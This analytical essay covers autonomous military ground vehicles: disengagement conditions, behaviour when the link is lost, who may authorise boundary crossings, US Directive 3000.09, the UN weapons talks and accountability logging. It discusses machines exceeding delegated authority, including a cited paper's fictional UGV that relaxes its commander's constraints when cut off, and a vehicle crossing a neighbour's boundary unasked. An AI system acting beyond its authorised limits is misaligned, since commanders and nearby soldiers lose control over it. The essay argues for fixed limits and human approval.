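Armies already do this for soldiers in defence. Under paragraph A-73 of FM 3-90, defenders move to their next position when the enemy crosses a disengagement line, which is a phase line on identifiable terrain. Commanders use it to keep a unit from being caught in a fight it cannot break off. The criteria for disengaging can include friendly losses, the number of enemy vehicles, a set time or enemy movement towards a flank. Commanders can draw several lines, one for each weapon system or for each move in a longer withdrawal.

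A battle position is a defensive location that faces the enemy's likely approach. Paragraph A-72 says that a unit does not normally hold one at all costs, and that the commander who assigns it should specify when the unit may leave. If the order is to defend the position, the unit's commander may move off it. If the order is to retain it, he needs to know which specific conditions must be met before the unit can leave.

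"Retain" is easier to program than "defend", though it sounds harsher, because it comes with a list of conditions, whereas "defend" leaves the decision to the person on the spot. A staff that ordered a UGV to defend a position would also have to list conditions or leave the decision to an operator. If the list were empty, the vehicle would stay there until the enemy destroyed it.

Suppose an armed UGV holds the far edge of the objective at 2,700 m, and its next position is 300 m behind it. A disengagement line, here called GREEN, has to give it time to get there. Ukrainian UGVs can take two hours to cross a 20 km grey zone, according to Space4Peace's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots*, a copy of a Space.com article. At that speed, 10 km/h, the UGV would take 108 seconds to move 300 m. In an example about when to call for artillery in a desert, the Army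 assumes that the enemy drives 2 km in three minutes. Enemy vehicles moving that fast would cover 1,200 m in 108 seconds. GREEN must therefore be at least 3,900 m forward, and farther if the UGV is to escape the enemy's guns as well as its vehicles.

The stored order might be to retain the position until three enemy tanks have crossed GREEN, the enemy appears on the eastern flank, or it is 0630, and then drive to 2,400 m by a given route. The vehicle needs different information to check each condition.

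| Condition | What the vehicle needs |
|---|---|
| A set time | A clock |
| Own damage, ammunition or battery level | Sensors on board |
| Friendly losses | Reports from other units, and so a working link |
| Enemy vehicles across GREEN | The position of distant vehicles and proof that they are hostile |
| Three tanks | Recognition of the type, without counting one tank twice |
| Enemy moving to a flank | A view to the side, and tracking over several minutes |

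GREEN is 900 m beyond BLUE, so the UGV may not drive forward to check. It needs an observer, such as a drone. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that drones overhead detected enemy movement and passed the data to the remote operator of the Droid that reportedly held a position for 45 days.

Software can do some of the detecting. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA trial at Fort Knox in which four UGVs moved and detected targets by themselves, while a human had to approve any firing. Because the threats were simulated and the operator had sent the vehicles to an area named in a tip-off, the trial is weak evidence that a UGV could count tanks through smoke while under attack.

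An enemy who learned the conditions could also fake them. FM 3-90 recommends using false targets to mislead an attacker, and three decoy tanks past GREEN might cause a UGV to abandon its position. It is probably best for a human to confirm conditions about the enemy while a link exists, and for the vehicle to apply conditions about time and its own state by itself.

### When the link fails under fire

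Most ground robots at the front cannot apply conditions like these once they lose contact. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a UGV that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state, and is vulnerable in both cases. Jamming, terrain, buildings and tree lines can all cut the signal.

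A stopped robot can put people back in danger. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost communication, especially behind buildings and in ditches, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian infantry had to steer UGVs with handheld consoles after Russian forces lost access to Starlink.

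Robots for other dangerous places often drive back instead. *UGV-CBRN* (2024) describes a disaster-response vehicle that returns to its starting point when it loses contact with its operator. The legged robots in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) retraced their path after several failed attempts to contact the base station, but only until the connection came back. A supervisor could also set how long a robot explored out of contact before heading home. Satellite jamming need not prevent a return. The drone in *There's No Place Like Home* (2018) learned its outward route by camera and could follow it back without GPS, though the researchers only simulated the GPS failure.

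Because the outward route was inside the lines, a UGV that retraces it will stay inside them unless someone has moved the lines. But none of these three systems was under fire. In combat, the enemy may have watched the UGV go out and put a mine or a drone on its route. If the way back were as dangerous as the worst routes the Ukrainian officer described, only one UGV in 25 would complete the round trip.

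A UGV that loses its link under fire should therefore first drive to the nearest stored cover position inside its lines, then retrace its route only as far as the last place where the link worked. It should head home only if its order gives a time for doing so. Tree canopy can weaken a Starlink signal, according to Space4Peace, so the staff should choose hiding places where someone has tested the connection, or have the UGV come out briefly at set times to transmit.

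If communications stay down, the vehicle's permission to be on the forward ground will eventually expire, possibly while it is sheltering from enemy fire at 2,900 m. It should leave for 2,500 m before the permission expires, even if hiding looks safer, because friendly gunners will treat the ground as clear of friendly forces after that. It should allow more than the two minutes it would allow for the move on a quiet day. If it can no longer move, it should erase its map and shut down, and nobody should go to collect it until the gunners confirm that they have stopped firing.

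## Who may authorise a crossing, and what do policy and law require?

A UGV's commander can decide much about its trip, including whether to risk losing it, but he often has no authority to let it cross a line. On the example map, he cannot waive BLUE, which the brigade set, or the eastern boundary, which he shares with a neighbour. If he writes "cross the boundary if you have to" into the vehicle's orders without the neighbour's agreement or an order from above, he exceeds his authority.

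### What a commander can delegate

A commander can delegate any freedom he holds. He has wide freedom inside the zone, so he can let the vehicle choose its route, speed and hiding places there. He can also let it pass a halt he ordered himself, but not one the brigade ordered.

The vehicle can work out that it needs to cross a boundary, draft the request and keep to the terms of the answer. But the neighbouring commander should decide whether to allow it, because he has to judge whether he can warn his soldiers in time and whether he wants the vehicle there. People should also decide whether to move a line, since every unit and gun crew that uses the line has to learn of the change.

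Vehicles may also pass work to each other. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three co-authors envisage a machine that splits up its mission and delegates the parts to other machines. Permission to cross should not transfer with the task. If a neighbouring commander agreed to one UGV crossing at 0510, and that UGV hands its load to a second one that arrives at 0540, his soldiers will see a vehicle nobody told them about.

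### Writing the delegation limit

In the same paper's casualty-evacuation story, the delegation limit is a single number, 5% of the travel time. An order for a crossing needs more than one number. If the neighbour agrees that the ammunition UGV may use the ford 100 m beyond the eastern boundary, the order could read as follows.

| Part of the limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Cross only between 1,850 and 2,150 m forward, and go no more than 200 m east of the boundary |
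| Time | Enter between 0500 and 0520, and be back inside the zone by 0530 |
| Use | This vehicle only, once |
| Reports | Report before entering and wait for an acknowledgement; report again on leaving |
| Lost contact | If outside the strip, stay out; if already in it, finish the crossing |
| Never covered | BLUE, and the boundary anywhere outside this strip |

The strip must allow for error in the vehicle's position. With a standard error of 20 m, the 99.9% margin is 62 m, so a vehicle needs a strip at least 162 m wide to reach a ford 100 m out. With average dead reckoning over 2,000 m, the margin is 179 m and the strip must be at least 279 m wide. The neighbour may reasonably refuse to give up that much ground and ask for a vehicle with a better position fix.

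The order needs a latest time of entry as well as a deadline for leaving. Otherwise the vehicle could enter at 0529 and lose permission a minute later, midstream. Covering the 300 m outside the zone takes one minute at 5 m/s, so ten minutes leaves plenty of time for slow wading.

The limit on detours inside the zone can be looser, but it should cap their total time. A vehicle that may leave its route for ten minutes at a time could do so five times and arrive 50 minutes late without breaking its orders. For a boundary, the order also has to require the vehicle to request permission to cross and wait for an answer, which the order in the evacuation story did not.

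### Human command or human control

*Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth and co-authors, argues against an older idea, meaningful human control. The paper traces that idea to the worry that autonomous weapons could operate over a wide area for a long time without access to a human supervisor. Supporters of meaningful human control have never agreed on one definition, but the paper draws on two earlier reviews to list four common elements. Operators need enough training and information to make sound decisions, and they need the means and time to intervene. The system must be predictable and reliable, and an accountability framework must cover it from design to retirement.

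The requirement for time to intervene determines how far before a boundary a vehicle must alert its operator. If the operator needs 30 s to read an alert, look at the map and decide, a vehicle driving at 5 m/s has to send the alert at least 150 m before the line. An alert at 20 m gives him four seconds, which is probably too short for him to exercise control.

The best argument for human control is that a person can know or find out things the vehicle can't. An operator can call the neighbouring unit and ask where its mines are. He can also notice that a request makes no sense, for example when the vehicle reports a bridge as destroyed but its own video shows the bridge standing. If he has a working way to stop the vehicle, he may be able to keep a software mistake from causing an accident.

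Hepworth and his co-authors reply that constant supervision depends on a radio link, which the enemy will attack, so an army that requires it gives its opponent an easy way to stop its robots. Waiting for a human also gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They add that armies have never run on constant supervision, because commanders delegate by stating their intent and remain responsible for the result. They apply the same arrangement to machines and call it meaningful human command.

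Supporters of control have a good answer to the point about radio, which is that a human can exercise control before the vehicle leaves by deciding where it may go and for how long. Even the definition in *Meaningful Human Command* does not require remote driving. The paper also notes that the United Nations expert group now uses a broader phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

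S. Kate Devitt's earlier version of human command is closer to this than the one Hepworth and his co-authors propose. They credit the term to Devitt's 2023 paper, which modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients decide what doctors should do if they can no longer be asked. Devitt wanted commanders to write similar well-bounded instructions for a range of situations. An order to withdraw at 0630, or to leave forward ground 20 minutes after the last confirmation, would be one. Hepworth and his co-authors delegate more. In their story, the UGV may relax the commander's constraints when it loses contact, if that serves the commander's intent.

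### Trust

Armies that let subordinates depart from a plan rely on mutual trust, and *Meaningful Human Command* concedes that such trust does not apply to machines. The paper starts from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command a machine could meet. Bunker answered "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and his co-authors change the last four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and keep the "no" for trust.

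That "no" is awkward for their argument, because the Australian doctrine they cite treats trust between commanders and subordinates as necessary for initiative. They reply that one-way confidence can be enough, because the commander has seen the machine perform, knows its limits and keeps some oversight. On this view, the machine does not have to trust the commander in return.

This reply is fair for a task inside the unit's own zone but much weaker at a boundary. The commander may have trained with the vehicle for months, but the neighbouring machine-gun crew, who have to hold their fire, probably haven't. The evidence for the four upgraded answers is also thin, since it comes largely from the fictional evacuation, in which the UGV does what its inventors wanted.

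Soldiers can also trust a machine too much. *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a supply UGV that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with him, like a military dog, when a software quirk makes it prioritise a familiar beacon. The paper calls this benign, but it would be less so if the sergeant walked across the boundary to talk to the neighbouring unit and the vehicle followed him.

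For lines on a map, the disagreement is mostly about what the vehicle should do when the link fails. A supporter of human control could accept a vehicle that drives itself while out of contact, as long as it stays on ground that a person has approved, and a supporter of human command could accept a boundary that stays fixed even then, because a commander's orders also include limits. The vehicle should use the commander's intent to choose between permitted routes and treat the lines as fixed. It would fail some missions that a bold human driver would have completed, but an enemy would gain nothing at the boundary by jamming the link.

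### What the American directive requires

The main US policy in this field is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when those weapons use force. The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

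The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fit what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no distances or times, so the commander has to supply them, and someone has to put them into a form the weapon's software can use.

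The paragraph governs attacks on targets, not driving. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to a supply UGV, even one that drove itself the whole way. An unarmed UGV's duty to stop at BLUE comes from its unit's orders.

An armed UGV falls under the directive, but the area where it may engage targets can differ from the area where it may move. On the example map, a UGV at 2,950 m might have permission to engage targets as far as 3,500 m forward. It could then fire at a tank at 3,400 m and stay within both limits, but driving to 3,050 m would break the limit of advance, even if it had not fired and so had no engagement to end. The US Department of Defense would still have reason to object, because the directive also requires designers to minimise failures and, for AI functions, calls for the ability to deactivate a system that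 behaves in unintended ways.

The directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to stop or ask. This is nearly the opposite of the default in the evacuation story, where the cut-off UGV acted with more autonomy and kept going. The defaults differ partly because a weapon that stops firing usually does no further harm, whereas a passenger may die if an ambulance stops in a wood. For a boundary, the directive's default works well if "stop" means staying on the permitted side and "ask" includes driving back to where the radio last worked.

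Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins, and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms or to the intended operating environment can require a new review. An army therefore can't treat adding a self-aiming gun to a supply UGV as a minor upgrade. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt from the senior review if they engage only materiel targets (objects, not people). This exemption might cover UGVs under drone attack.

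Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons, and wrote that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

The wording may change soon, if it hasn't already. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A vehicle that gave itself permission to enter a neighbour's area would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

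Other American documents point towards looser supervision of weapons. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns the choice of targets, and neither statement establishes who may authorise an unarmed vehicle to cross a boundary.

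### The UN talks and the Red Cross

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria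 and five other states to start formal treaty negotiations failed. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). LB.ua reports that Ukraine, one of the heaviest users of ground robots, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the November conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open. The expert group's 2023 report included limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation among the measures for states to take when necessary. Press coverage of the conference does not make clear whether the newer elements keep these limits.

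The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended similar limits since 2021. It worries more broadly that users of an autonomous weapon may be unable to predict or limit its effects, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. After the conference, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It also pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, A News reports.

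A treaty limit on area would look like a boundary on the map, but it would protect civilians, and no commander could waive it. Suppose a village lies inside a unit's zone. The unit's boundaries allow an armed UGV to drive there, but a treaty rule might forbid it to select targets there by itself. The software should store such a limit separately, with a code showing that nobody in the chain of command can lift it.

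Any instrument that comes out of the talks on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a supply UGV, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. However, a boundary between two friendly units is an internal order, so crossing one does not by itself break that law. International borders and ceasefire lines are different, and an order should clearly distinguish them from ordinary boundaries.

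### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the UGV crosses the eastern boundary without permission. The neighbour's machine-gun crew fires on it, and the enemy sees the muzzle flashes and shells the position, wounding two soldiers. A person has to answer for a crossing the vehicle makes on its own, because nobody can discipline the vehicle. McMaster, by contrast, could explain to his superiors why he had passed his limit, and they could have punished him if they disagreed.

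Some critics fear an "accountability gap", in which no human made the decision that did the damage. *Meaningful Human Command* rejects this because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of such a system. That is true, and an investigator should examine that chain. But the paper also argues for accountability at the level of the whole military unit, which could spread responsibility for the two wounded soldiers thinly across a hundred people. The American directive focuses more on individuals. Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care, and personnel remain responsible for how they use its AI functions. But the directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so an inquiry into a supply UGV would have to rely on ordinary military rules.

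The person who should answer depends on why the vehicle crossed.

| Cause of the crossing | Who should probably answer | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loaded the wrong boundary | Whoever loaded and checked it | The order, the stored lines and the back brief |
| The order let the vehicle ignore the boundary when cut off | The commander who approved the order | The delegation limit and who approved it |
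| The lines and order were right, but the software failed | Those who built, tested and accepted it, or a commander who knew of the fault | Software version, planned route and monitor warnings |
| An operator drove it across | The operator, or whoever told him to | Times at which control changed hands |
| The neighbour agreed but warned nobody | The neighbouring headquarters | The request, the reply and the warning, if any |
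| The enemy spoofed its position | Perhaps nobody, unless the margin was careless | Satellite and wheel measurements, and the chosen margin |

Several causes can combine. For example, a commander might accept a 95% margin because he expects an accurate position, while the staff know that jamming has been heavy all morning and don't tell him.

The log must record the time of each event, since an approval given after a crossing can otherwise be mistaken for one given before it. If the vehicle crossed at 0512 and the commander replied "approved" at 0515, the crossing was unauthorised for three minutes. If the machine gun fired at 0513, it fired before the commander approved the crossing.

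The vehicle's log is also incomplete, because it can't show a message that never arrived. Headquarters therefore has to keep its own list of every change to the lines, with the time it sent each one and the acknowledgements it received. In the evacuation story, the UGV reviews its own mission afterwards. That review might help improve its software, but an investigator needs the original measurements, because if the vehicle misjudged its position, its review will contain the same error.

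A basic log takes little space. If the vehicle records its position, estimated error, speed, driving mode and the version number of its lines at 100 bytes a second, a five-hour trip produces 1.8 MB. Video takes far more, so the vehicle could keep only footage from the minutes around a warning or a crossing.

Keeping the log may conflict with erasing the map before capture, because a log that contains a copy of the boundaries must also be erased. The vehicle can avoid this by recording only the version number of the lines, which headquarters can look up later. It should also send the log back in small pieces whenever it has a link and encrypt the copy on board, since the enemy could use a record of its movements to find the places it supplies.

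Armies may not collect such records unless someone requires them to. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring, but the review's director pointed out that they are a non-binding memo. An army that wants to know why its UGV crossed a boundary should make the log a condition of purchase.
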